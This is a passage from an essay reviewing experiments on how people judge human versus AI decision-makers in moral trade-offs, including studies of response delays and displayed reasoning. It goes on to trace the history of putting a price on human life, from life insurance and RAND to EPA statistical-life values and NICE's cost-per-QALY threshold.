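The training raised switching by 0.56 points for the employee but only 0.17 for the algorithm, presumably because people already expected the algorithm to maximize. Since the training counted against a human too, people were not objecting only to machines. Once participants knew that both would maximize, the gap between human and algorithm fell by about half, from 0.81 to 0.42. The remaining gap could be a dislike of machines, but Dietvorst and Bartels suggest instead that people may expect a human to keep considering moral rules even after such training.

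In the same figures, saying nothing about the algorithm's method spared the insurer only 0.17 points, because people assumed the worst anyway. However, the description was abstract, and a screen that showed one patient's life beside a price might anger people far more than a phrase about measurable costs and benefits.

The description also didn't specify which outcomes the insurer would maximize. Participants may have assumed the insurer would maximize profit, in which case they were objecting partly to the goal. The envelope game of Hoffman and colleagues would predict that objection, since it explains why people distrust those who weigh costs to themselves. Participants might have objected less to an algorithm that maximized patients' health.

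### Objections to the machine

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) held the choice constant and changed who made it. In one of their nine studies, a car has hit a boy named Jason. Without an operation he will probably be paralysed for life, but the operation has a 5% chance of killing him. His parents cannot be reached. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. Participants rated how acceptable it was for each to make the decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. In a later study the story ended well, and other studies covered driving, parole and a drone strike.

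| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Operation, and Jason dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Operation, and Jason recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Neither the choice about Jason nor its result can explain the gap, because both were the same for the human and the machine. Bigman and Gray attribute much of the gap to the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Yet when they gave HealthComp an expressive voice and had it say it could feel emotions, its acceptability hardly changed (2.43 against 2.29 for a flat voice). They suggest that an emotional machine may also be unnerving. Participants could also have assumed that HealthComp maximized and Dr. Jones did not, so the gap may partly reflect a dislike of maximizing.

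People were much more willing to let a machine advise than decide. Of 100 participants, 64 wanted Dr. Jones to decide with HealthComp's advice, 32 wanted him to decide without it and 4 wanted HealthComp to decide. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about allocating kidneys, most participants also wanted a human to make the final decision, though many hoped AI could correct human errors.

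Evidence of greater skill can also reduce the aversion. When participants compared Dr. Jones and HealthComp directly, 7% chose HealthComp if both had a 75% success rate, and 72% chose it if its rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. But in a version where each participant judged only one decision-maker, the higher success rate made no significant difference.

### Objections to the choice

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper, seems to point the other way. In its two experiments, 316 people judged a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save several. They expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They generally thought the human was permitted to make the sacrifice, but blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

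The two findings are compatible because Bigman and Gray asked whether a machine should decide, while Malle and colleagues asked what it should do when it has to. Somebody can oppose putting a robot in charge and still think that a robot in charge should save the larger number. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments that led researchers to a similar conclusion, that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions.

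People do not always want robots to save the greater number. Across the eight experiments in *Innocence over utilitarianism* (3,752 participants), people judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. How the one person dies also matters. Scheutz and Malle note that the death in the 2015 story was a side effect of saving the others, and they wrote a new story in which the agent uses one person as a means of saving four.

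Myers and Everett tested both kinds of death. Their first study presented 1,008 people with moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone could divert poisonous gas from a hospital room with six patients into a room with one soldier. In another, someone could smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding the people hiding in a cellar. A human or AI adviser recommended either making the sacrifice for "the greater good" or refusing because killing is wrong.

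Participants trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. They also trusted advisers less for recommending a sacrifice when the death was the means of saving the others, but more when it was a side effect. Much of this difference reflected participants' own views, since 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas and only 42% did in the others. Once the researchers controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice, advisers who recommended a sacrifice were trusted less in both kinds of dilemma.

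Being an AI and giving utilitarian advice therefore each reduced trust, but the combination was not clearly worse than the two effects added together, since the interaction was not significant overall in either study that tested it. In the second study, with 1,030 people, recommending a sacrifice reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI advisers once the researchers controlled for agreement. This result is tentative because the first study found no such difference, but it fits the insurance experiment, in which maximizing also counted more heavily against a human.

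When participants agreed with an adviser, they were less confident that they would agree again on a different problem if the adviser was an AI than if it was a human. A hospital might therefore gain little lasting trust from software that gives one answer people like. In the study about James, participants trusted the adviser who always refused to kill more than any other, including the one who made an exception to save 1,000 people. This resembles the envelope game, in which people prefer partners who will resist any temptation.

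Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports on an experiment by the communication researchers Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao. They had 447 people in China chat about stress for about six minutes with a chatbot that was either warm, with emojis, or formal and efficient. The chatbot then gave scripted advice on a dilemma, either accepting harm to one person to help more people or refusing to cause harm.

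Tone alone made little difference. When nobody's life was at risk, participants tended to trust the warm chatbot more. In life-or-death dilemmas, they saw the formal one as more capable of moral choice and feeling, particularly when it gave utilitarian advice. They also attributed slightly more moral emotion to a chatbot that accepted the sacrifice than to one that refused, perhaps because they read the advice as concern for the people it would save. Most participants were young, urban and well educated, and their reactions to a six-minute chat may be a poor guide to how people respond to systems they use for months.

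No experiment here varied the decision-maker, the method and the choice separately:

| Experiment | Human or machine | Method | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and Bartels, final experiment | Varied | Varied | Never revealed |
| Bigman and Gray, Jason's operation | Varied | Not described | Always operates |
| Malle and colleagues | Varied | Not described | Varied |
| Myers and Everett, first two studies | Varied | Changed together with the choice | Varied |

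The experiments suggest that all three objections are real. People accept machines less than humans even when both make the same choice, accept humans less when those humans maximize, and have less trust in advisers they disagree with.

### Machines that enforce a rule

People may be more comfortable with an AI that applies a moral rule than with one that sets the rule. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked 302 people about a clothing company that could raise its profits by tolerating forced labour among its suppliers. Some read that the company had adopted outside labour standards and needed somebody to enforce them, while others read that it needed somebody to set its standards. Participants then rated whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI).

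The AI's average score was 46.89 for enforcing the standards, slightly below the midpoint, and 34.47 for setting them. When explaining their answers, 35% of people who read about enforcement mentioned that an AI has no selfish motives, compared with 18% of those who read about setting the standards.

In the researchers' four earlier experiments, people clearly preferred companies that used an AI enforcer. For example, 259 people were more willing to buy running shoes if an AI checked the factories than if an executive did (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). But the stories in these experiments mentioned that executives' pay depended on profits or otherwise stressed the financial temptation, so the AI may have looked good mainly because it was compared with a person who had a reason to cheat. One experiment also failed to confirm the researchers' explanation. Telling participants that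 the enforcer had previously put money before ethics should have removed the AI's advantage, but the advantage was unchanged.

An enforcer of labour standards protects a sacred value by refusing to trade it for money. Software that applied NICE's cost limits would also enforce a rule that people had set, but that rule trades health for money. These experiments do not show whether patients would see such software as an impartial enforcer or as a maximizer.

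### Lives against money

Most of these experiments set lives against other lives, which makes them tragic trade-offs. The results may therefore understate the anger that a taboo trade-off would cause.

The insurer's decision about prescriptions comes closest to a taboo trade-off, because it presumably sets customers' health against the insurer's costs. But the description participants read did not mention a particular patient, a price or a risk of death. The clothing company weighed fair treatment of workers against profit, with no life directly at stake. Bigman and Gray also ran a medical study in which choosing the machine would save money, but they called its results ambiguous and left it out of their main article.

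Dietvorst and Bartels describe a suitable case but did not test it. They expect people to accept an algorithm that recommends a product change that would save three lives at no cost, and to object to one that weighs the same three lives against a cost of $15 million. This cost is $5 million per life, well below the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million value for a statistical life. An algorithm using the department's figure would recommend the change, so an experiment based on this case could test whether people resent an algorithm for considering money even when it recommends saving the lives.

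## Experiments on watching an AI think

People gave Robert less credit for saving Johnny when he took a long time to decide, apparently because they thought the money had tempted him. If an AI model recommends the same transplant after a long pause or several pages of reasoning, people could draw the same conclusion, or they could think that the model was being thorough or that the server was overloaded. Researchers have tested how people react to an AI's delays and visible reasoning, but mostly on tasks where nobody's life is at stake, such as forecasting sales or giving personal advice.

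### Slow algorithms and slow people

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. In one, people imagined working in university admissions and consulting either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast about how well students would do. They read that each prediction had arrived, for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause". They thought slow predictions were more accurate than fast ones when they came from a colleague, but less accurate when they came from StatCast.

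Another of the studies, in which 486 people judged sales forecasts, helps explain the difference. The table shows how accurate they thought the forecasts were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who made the forecast | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Responding slowly raised the colleague's ratings far more than it lowered the algorithm's. Participants assumed that both had put more effort into the slow forecasts, but this extra effort improved ratings only for the colleague. 81% of participants considered forecasting difficult for a person, and 79% considered it easy for an algorithm. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may also think a slow algorithm is faulty.

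Two further studies tested the role of difficulty by telling 200 people that each prediction was either easy, because plenty of information was available, or very difficult, because there was hardly any. When the task was difficult, people thought slow predictions were more accurate than quick ones. When it was easy, they thought slow predictions were less accurate in one study and about as accurate in the other. Slowness still helped colleagues more than algorithms, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation.

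People also preferred quick algorithms when money was at stake. In the last study, 200 people saw an algorithm's forecasts for 12 football matches. Some forecasts had supposedly taken about 1 to 3 seconds and others 11 to 13 seconds. Each person picked three forecasts and earned five pence for each one that came true. They picked quick forecasts 63.5% of the time. In another football study, the gap in ratings between quick and slow forecasts grew from 0.44 points on the first match to 0.78 on the twelfth, so the penalty for slowness may increase as people get used to a system.

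Even for humans, these results differ from the findings about Robert. People took a colleague's slowness as a sign of effort rather than temptation, presumably because a forecaster gains nothing by getting the answer wrong. Efendić and colleagues note that moral decisions may work differently, and leave to later research how people react when an algorithm makes such decisions slowly.

### Slow chatbots

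In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to use a chatbot for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a friend about a career change, and delayed the first word of every answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful (5.76 on a 7-point scale) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the answers as less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). The wait had no significant effect on trust.

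Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% thought the chatbot had been thinking or processing. Others suspected a technical problem, and the largest group said the delay made little or no difference. Tan and colleagues found no theme in the comments about the chatbot struggling to choose between a good option and a bad one, but people have little reason to imagine that struggle over a slogan.

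In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied people asking their own questions on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer, which appeared in a fraction of a second. New answers streamed onto the screen as the model produced them. The researchers found 265 texts that had received clear votes in both forms. The same texts won 57% of these votes when streamed and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to call a text incorrect when it appeared at once.

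Waiting longer for a streamed answer brought no detectable benefit. Chen and colleagues used days when a model ran slowly for everybody to separate the effect of waiting from the difficulty of the question. They estimate that doubling the wait changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. Doubling the wait also made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question, from a baseline of 23%.

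People may therefore like watching an answer appear gradually but not care how long it takes. They might be giving the model credit for visible work or finding the text easier to follow at that pace, and the votes don't show which. Many of the reused answers were to short questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", so the size of the effect may not predict how patients would react to medical advice.

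### What people think a machine is doing

Users' ideas about machines may have changed between 2020 and 2026. The algorithm in the earlier studies was a statistical tool, which people expected to finish a calculation almost instantly. Companies now offer "fast" and "thinking" versions of their chatbots, which encourages users to believe that a model can do better by taking longer. If Efendić and colleagues' explanation is right, people who now consider some tasks difficult for a machine should also judge it more favorably for taking longer on them.

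But nobody seems to have repeated the StatCast studies with people who are used to chatbots, and the newer experiments differ in other ways. A sales forecast turns out right or wrong, while advice to a friend usually doesn't. Efendić and colleagues asked about accuracy, and Tan and colleagues found their clearest effect on thoughtfulness. Even in 2020, there was an exception in a supplementary study, where people thought an algorithm of average expertise was more accurate when it was slow. The apparent change could therefore come from the tasks and questions as much as from the users.

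How people judge the time a model takes to advise on a transplant depends largely on whether they think the decision is hard for it. Those who expect software to maximize some outcome may think it only has to compare two numbers and wonder why it needs a minute, while those who think it considers the family's situation may find a minute too short.

### Reading the reasoning

Written reasoning gives people something to judge, while a delay leaves them guessing what the model is doing. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) is the closest test of the effect of the reasoning's length. People made decisions with an AI's advice and saw either no reasoning, a brief version or an extensive one. The table shows how often their final decision agreed with the AI's.

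| What participants knew | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what the AI knew | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| An important fact that the AI lacked | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

Seeing the reasoning made people slightly more likely to follow the AI, even when they knew it was missing something important. Whether the reasoning was brief or extensive made no detectable difference, but nothing in the task made deliberation look improper.

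The content of the displayed thinking can matter more. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people tell a chatbot about a bad habit and a difficult feeling. Before giving advice, the chatbot either showed no thinking or spent five seconds displaying a short statement that promised emotional support or reliable expertise. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice in every condition. Compared with people who saw no thinking, those promised expertise gave higher ratings for understanding and trust (71.6 against 61.7 out of 100), and those promised support rated the chatbot as warmer (4.71 against 4.01 out of 7).

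These statements expressed only good intentions, so they reveal little about how people would react to a model that compares a child with a budget. The thinking also always took five seconds, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of the wait. Some participants called the sympathy fake, and others were disappointed when a short, basic answer followed an impressive display of thinking. A hospital's model could cause similar disappointment on a larger scale if it wrote at length about how precious Johnny's life is and then refused to pay for his transplant.

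### Reasons that persuade and errors that people miss

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* compares an AI that gives reasons with one that doesn't. Its 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas, most about sacrificing one person to save several. A control group answered alone. The others first heard answers from four actors on a video call, from what they believed was an AI, or from the same supposed AI with a sentence or two of justification. On 12 dilemmas, these answers went against what people normally consider moral.

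On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, participants averaged 1.56 after hearing only the AI's answers and 1.23 after hearing its reasons. Those who heard human actors averaged 1.12, which was not significantly different from the score for the AI with reasons. But in the actor group, 56% of spoken answers differed sharply from what the same person wrote down privately, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. The AI's reasons seem to have changed people's minds, while the actors seem mostly to have made people reluctant to disagree in public.

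The participant who called the AI a "soulless machine" had heard no reasons from it. In interviews, people who had heard reasons tended to describe the AI as well informed about ethics but lacking in empathy. So *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* gives some support to the idea that people imagine a cold calculation when a machine gives no reasons, as customers did in the insurance experiment of Dietvorst and Bartels. However, the AI's reasons were short appeals to moral principles, and the dilemmas weighed lives against other lives rather than money. A reason that mentioned the price of a liver transplant might have had the opposite effect.

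People can also accept bad reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants a picture and description of a moral situation, followed by an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or contained a planted error.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
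|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing an important step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Includes an invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants' trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (0.82). Those who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as those who read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who noticed one trusted it much less (1.99). Bad reasoning can also put people off a verdict, so these results don't prove that agreeing with a verdict makes people careless. Contradictions and invented details clearly lowered trust. Confident wording made participants less likely to report an error (40.5%, against 47.0% for neutral wording) but did not change their trust in the system.

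If readers of a transplant recommendation behaved similarly, those who wanted Johnny to live might hardly examine the reasoning behind a decision to save him, while his parents would probably read a refusal line by line. Readers would also be more likely to miss a failure to mention money than a contradiction, because Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the hardest errors to detect.

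Many people may not finish a long text. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people understood summaries and after-the-fact explanations better than the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its reasoning in full. A patient might skim ten pages and miss a sentence comparing a life with a salary budget, then become furious when a newspaper prints it.

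### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown people an AI weighing a life against money and varied how long it takes or how much it writes. Robert's story could provide one. Each participant would read a single version, in which:

- the choice is taboo (Johnny or the hospital's other needs) or tragic (Johnny or the other sick boy);
- Robert or an AI model decides;
- the visible reasoning is one paragraph or several pages long;
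- Johnny gets the transplant or doesn't.

That makes sixteen versions. To keep the comparison fair, participants would read the same text whether it came from Robert's private notes or from the model. They would answer the original questions about outrage and punishment, and those who read about the AI would also say whether the hospital or the developer deserved to be punished.

The table shows the predicted effect of the longer text on outrage, compared with the shorter text in the same situation. In the tragic versions, the predictions are the same whichever boy gets the liver.

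| Situation | Sacred-value protection | Tug-of-war between motives | Envelope game | Credit for effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo, Robert saves Johnny | More outrage | More | No change | Less |
| Taboo, AI saves Johnny | More | More, if people think it has motives | No change | Less, if the task seems hard for an AI |
| Taboo, Robert refuses | More | Less | No change | Less |
| Taboo, AI refuses | More | Less, if people think it has motives | No change | Less, if the task seems hard for an AI |
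| Tragic, Robert chooses | Less | No prediction | No change | Less |
| Tragic, AI chooses | Less | No prediction | No change | Less, if the task seems hard for an AI |

The last column applies Efendić and colleagues' explanation of accuracy judgments to outrage, which they did not study. If the task seems easy for an AI, people should not think better of it for reasoning at length, and might even think it faulty. The envelope game predicts no change because even one paragraph reveals that the decision-maker looked at the price, and the tragic versions contain no selfish temptation. To test the game properly, researchers would need an extra version in which Johnny gets the transplant and the text never mentions money. That version should cause the least outrage.

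Other theories make predictions about who decides or what the text contains, not its length. Bigman and Gray's results imply that people will find the AI less acceptable than Robert in all eight pairs of matching versions. Dietvorst and Bartels's results suggest that an openly calculating text will lower people's opinion of Robert more than their opinion of the AI. On Fiske's account, a text that gives each boy a numerical score could offend people even in the tragic versions.

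Length is also hard to vary on its own, because a longer text has more in it. Researchers should test two long texts, one that keeps returning to the price and one that looks for another way to pay. Otherwise, they could mistake a reaction to content for a reaction to length. They should also stream every text at the same speed, given Chen and colleagues' findings on answers that appear at once. Another version could replace the reasoning with a summary, as *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) does in a user study with physics, chemistry and maths problems.

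The experiment might need to be large. Tetlock and colleagues found a gap of almost two points between the Robert who quickly decides to save Johnny and the Robert who decides slowly, with fewer than 30 people per version. But Critcher and colleagues later found a gap of only about a sixth of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small between two versions, researchers would need about 565 people in each, or roughly 9,000 for all sixteen.

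## The historical record on putting a price on human life

Experiments capture how people react to a price on a life within minutes of reading about it, while historians can follow such reactions for decades. Some prices disgusted people at first and later became ordinary, while others seemed settled to experts until the public heard about them.

### Life insurance

A life insurance policy sets in advance how much money will be paid when someone dies. In the early nineteenth century, hardly any Americans bought one, although the policies were legal and prominent clergymen recommended them. Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral*, which describes the sociologist Viviana Zelizer's research, quotes a critic who asked whether a man had the right to make his own survival "the basis of a bargain". Wives stood to gain the most, but many opposed the policies because they feared tempting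 fate or saw the payout as "blood money". In *Human Values and the Market*, Zelizer attributes the resistance largely to such superstitions and to a belief that death should not be measured in money.

From the 1830s, life insurers mostly replaced financial arguments with appeals to piety and fatherly duty. They told men that a policy was unselfish because the buyer would never collect the money himself, and that a man who refused one was leaving his children to starve. Many companies also reorganised so that policyholders owned them, which looked charitable, though the executives still paid themselves well. Insurance in force grew from less than $5 million across 15 companies in 1840 to almost $205 million across 43 companies in 1860. *The Inversion of Morals in Markets* (Quinn, 2006) summarises Zelizer's account, in which providing for one's family became part of dying well.

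This looks like the reframing that worked for the drug company in McGraw and colleagues' experiments, where a price seemed fairer once it served a community. But the historian Sharon Ann Murphy (2010) argues in *Investing in Life* that earlier scholars exaggerated the clergy's opposition. According to *Rest Assured*, a review of her book in Commonplace, companies founded between 1812 and 1830 were already growing steadily before the supposed breakthrough of the 1840s.

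More families also came to depend on one man's wages in those years. States began to protect a widow's payout from her husband's creditors, which helped the value of insurance written more than triple between 1840 and 1845. Companies owned by their policyholders shared profits with them, so a policy became an investment for people with few other places to put their savings. A wife who rejected insurance in 1835 and welcomed it in 1850 may have changed her mind about death, or she may just have learned that creditors could no longer take the money.

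During the AIDS epidemic of the 1990s, companies began buying life insurance policies from dying people. The buyer paid the seller a lump sum, took over the premiums, and collected when the seller died, making more money the sooner that happened. Some people denounced the trade as a moral abomination, although Americans had accepted life insurance itself and had been buying it for well over a century. Quinn found that the trade's defenders first said it gave dying people dignity. When the business turned to wealthy older people, they defended it as an impersonal deal between parties who needed no protection, nearly the opposite of how insurers had won over families in the 1840s.

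### Bomber crews and the price of small risks

The official American price on life originated in a military plan. In 1949, the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a new research institute, to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. Banzhaf (2013) recounts in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* that RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers to find the one that would do the most damage for a fixed budget. They recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys, to overwhelm the Soviet defences. Many airmen would die, but the analysts had given their lives no weight because they saw no way to quantify them.

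The Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. They had other reasons to dislike the study, which also rejected the jets they wanted. But their complaint about the crews fits poorly with the idea that people are offended mainly by comparing lives with money, because the analysts had refused to make that comparison and so counted pilots as costing nothing.

RAND's economists responded by trying to work out what the price should be. Jack Hirshleifer wrote in a 1950 memo that a man might cost $10,000 to replace, but that the Air Force might prefer to lose $15,000 of equipment if it could save him. He defined the man's value as the most the Air Force would give up to save him, "cold-blooded as it may sound". Others at RAND opposed looking for a single figure and proposed showing commanders the cheapest plan for each number of deaths and letting them pick. The analysts would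 then not have to name a price, though the commanders' choice would still imply one.

Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, calculated such implied prices in his 1963 dissertation at Harvard. The Air Force had expected to spend $80 million designing an ejection capsule for one type of bomber. Carlson assumed that the capsule would save one to three lives a year and concluded that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at a minimum of between $1.17 million and $9 million. He also noticed that pilots accepted an extra risk of death of roughly 2.3 to 4.6 in 1,000 each year for $2,280 in additional pay. Dividing the pay by the risk gives $491,000 to $983,000 per life, but Carlson did not do this calculation. He seems to have thought that individuals accept risks rather than trade lives as governments do.

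His supervisor, the economist Thomas Schelling, joined the two ideas in 1968. Schelling said the worth of a human life was too "awesome" a question for economists. He asked instead what it was worth to make death slightly less likely, and argued that the people at risk should decide. He knew the public would react differently to the two questions. In a passage that Stafforini quotes, he predicted that strangers would flood the post office with coins for a six-year-old girl who needed an operation, but that few would give money to prevent a small rise in deaths from worsening hospitals.

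Officials deciding whether to build a safer road wanted a value per life saved, but markets and surveys could show only what people would pay to reduce a risk. Schelling's term "statistical life" linked the two. Banzhaf thinks that blurring the difference may have been what it took to persuade officials to use such values.

### How agencies adopted the figure

Until about 1980, US agencies mostly valued a death by the person's lost earnings, which came to a few hundred thousand dollars, much less than later estimates of the value of a life. In Merrefield's *Q&A*, Viscusi recalls that officials called this figure the "cost of death" because "value of life" sounded sacrilegious.

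The change came through a dispute over a rule on hazardous chemicals in the workplace. The White House budget office had rejected the rule because its costs exceeded its benefits. The government brought in Viscusi to analyse the dispute, and he replaced the cost of death with an estimate based on how much extra employers pay workers who do dangerous jobs. This gave $3 million to $4 million per life and made the benefits about ten times as large. Viscusi, who is describing his own success, says the White House approved the rule the day after his analysis arrived. He explains what followed by saying that agencies liked a figure that made their rules look ten times as valuable.

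Federal agencies were slow and inconsistent in adopting monetary values for human life. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988) reports that most agencies had documented their values poorly and that some had borrowed a figure without checking whether it suited their work. Carmakers' representatives told the Department of Transportation that $1 million was high enough. Agencies' values still differed in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. The department used $6.0 million and the EPA nearly $7.9 million, so preventing a death from pollution counted for almost a third more than preventing one on the road.

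### The senior death discount

In the early 2000s, the Bush administration promoted Clear Skies, a plan to cut pollution from power plants. One EPA analysis of the plan valued preventing a death at $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million for people over 70, on the reasoning that older people have fewer years to lose. At these values, preventing about 1.6 deaths among people over 70 was worth the same as preventing one death among younger people. The analysis therefore made a taboo trade-off by weighing lives against the cost of cleaner power plants, and it also ranked some lives above others.

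Critics called the EPA's age-adjusted analysis the "senior death discount". The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* describes a small protest by older people and environmentalists, some wearing stickers advertising a 37% discount. On May 7, 2003, the EPA's head, Christie Whitman, gave in. Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003) quotes her promise that the "EPA will not, I repeat, not, use age-adjusted analysis in decision making."

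The Federalist Society notes that the agency had also done an analysis using $6.1 million per life regardless of age. The discounted analysis valued a younger person's life 39% lower than that, but the slogan was about the gap between old and young. Unequal treatment probably offended people more than a low price did, though it was also easier to see, since noticing the cut for younger people meant comparing two technical analyses.

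People also blamed the discount for more of the drop in the plan's estimated benefits than it caused. The estimate was $93 billion without the discount and $11 billion in the analysis that used it. But even if every person saved had been over 70, cutting the value of a life from $6.1 million to $2.3 million would have reduced the $93 billion only to about $35 billion, so other assumptions must have accounted for the rest.

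Viscusi (2009), in *The devaluation of life*, calls the outcry irrational and points out that the reduced values were still among the highest in the federal government. According to Banzhaf, the sociologist Marion Fourcade replied that economists are only one voice in such debates and that the public may reject pricing lives altogether. Viscusi's charge of irrationality is too strong. A lower value makes a weaker pollution rule easier to justify, so an older person exposed to the pollution has a practical reason to object, whatever values other agencies use.

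### The cut that took four years to notice

In July 2008, the Associated Press reviewed more than a dozen years of EPA analyses and found that the agency had been lowering its value of a statistical life. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA* reports that, in 2008 dollars, the agency used about $7.8 million to $7.96 million until 2003, $7.15 million in a 2004 air-pollution rule, and $6.9 million in May 2008, when it left out the usual adjustment for inflation. Fahrenthold (2008), in *Cosmic Markdown*, reports a fall from $8.04 million to $7.22 million and attributes it to one office within the agency. Both sets of figures amount to a cut of roughly 10%.

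CBS News' *Life Not Worth As Much, Says Gov't Agency* reported that American lives, like the dollar, were losing value, and the comedian Stephen Colbert joked about the cut. The first reduction had appeared in a published analysis about four years earlier without causing a scandal. The scandal came only after a journalist compared the figures and described the change as a markdown on American lives.

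Some economists concluded that the name was the problem. In 2010, Trudy Ann Cameron called for "euthanizing" the term "value of a statistical life", which she considered a marketing failure, and proposed speaking of people's willingness to swap money for "microrisks". The EPA suggested "value of mortality risk reduction" for the same reason. A new name might prevent some misunderstanding, but it would not satisfy someone who understands the figure and thinks it too low. The soothing name of an older measure, the "cost of death", did not make it a better measure.

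### The EPA stops counting in dollars

Lives were again left out of an official calculation in January 2026, when the EPA issued a rule on pollution from new gas turbines. Its analysis counted the industry's costs in dollars but gave no dollar value for the health benefits of reducing ozone and PM2.5, the fine particles that damage hearts and lungs. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), the agency said its earlier estimates had given the public "false precision and confidence". It promised to resume valuing these benefits in dollars once it was confident enough in its modelling, and Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) describes the change as applying "for now".

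Under President Biden, the EPA estimated that its PM2.5 rule would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032, Newsday reports. At $10 million each, preventing 4,500 deaths would be worth $45 billion. An agency spokesperson told reporters that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering", according to Planet Detroit. Officials can, in principle, consider a number of deaths alongside a dollar total, but leaving these benefits out of the total has the same effect as setting them at zero. The uncertainty the EPA complained of is a reason to publish a range instead. Viscusi thought the public would easily grasp the message that "The government says your life is worth nothing", and he expected courts to overturn the policy.

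The change applied to two pollutants and left the measure in use elsewhere. Viscusi told Merrefield the same month that agencies across the government were using more than $10 million per life. He himself would choose $13 million, a little below the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million.

### A public threshold in Britain and a ban in America

Britain publishes a price for health and applies it to treatments that identifiable patients are waiting for. In April 2026, NICE raised its range from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* describes this as the first rise in 20 years. British prices rose by well over half in that time, so the old threshold lost more than a third of its real value. A missing inflation adjustment was part of what made headlines in America in 2008. Britain went without one for two decades, and although patients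 protested when NICE turned down particular drugs, the threshold's falling real value never caused a comparable scandal.

Public anger does not seem to have caused the increase either. A health minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026) presents it as part of a pharmaceutical trade deal with the United States. NICE expects the increase to allow three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. It already recommends 91% of the roughly 70 it evaluates. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000. Unless the health service's budget grows to match, the money for the extra medicines will come from other patients' care, a trade-off that a threshold in pounds does not show.

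American law, by contrast, restricts such calculations. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. It also barred a research institute that the act created from using one to recommend treatments. When Congress let Medicare negotiate drug prices in 2022, it prohibited the use of evidence that treats extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life as worth less than extending somebody else's.

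An example shows the objection behind these laws. Suppose a drug gives two people ten more years each. One is in full health and gains 10 QALYs. The other has a disability that the scale scores at 0.6 of full health, and gains 6. At £35,000 per QALY, the drug is worth buying at up to £350,000 for the first person but only £210,000 for the second. Disabled people can reasonably find that insulting even if they accept that budgets have limits. Congress was therefore objecting at least partly to ranking lives, as opponents of the senior death discount were, and the same government still prices statistical lives for road safety. The ban also doesn't provide any money, so Americans still go without expensive drugs, but no official has to publish the price at which that happens.

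### Why some prices became ordinary

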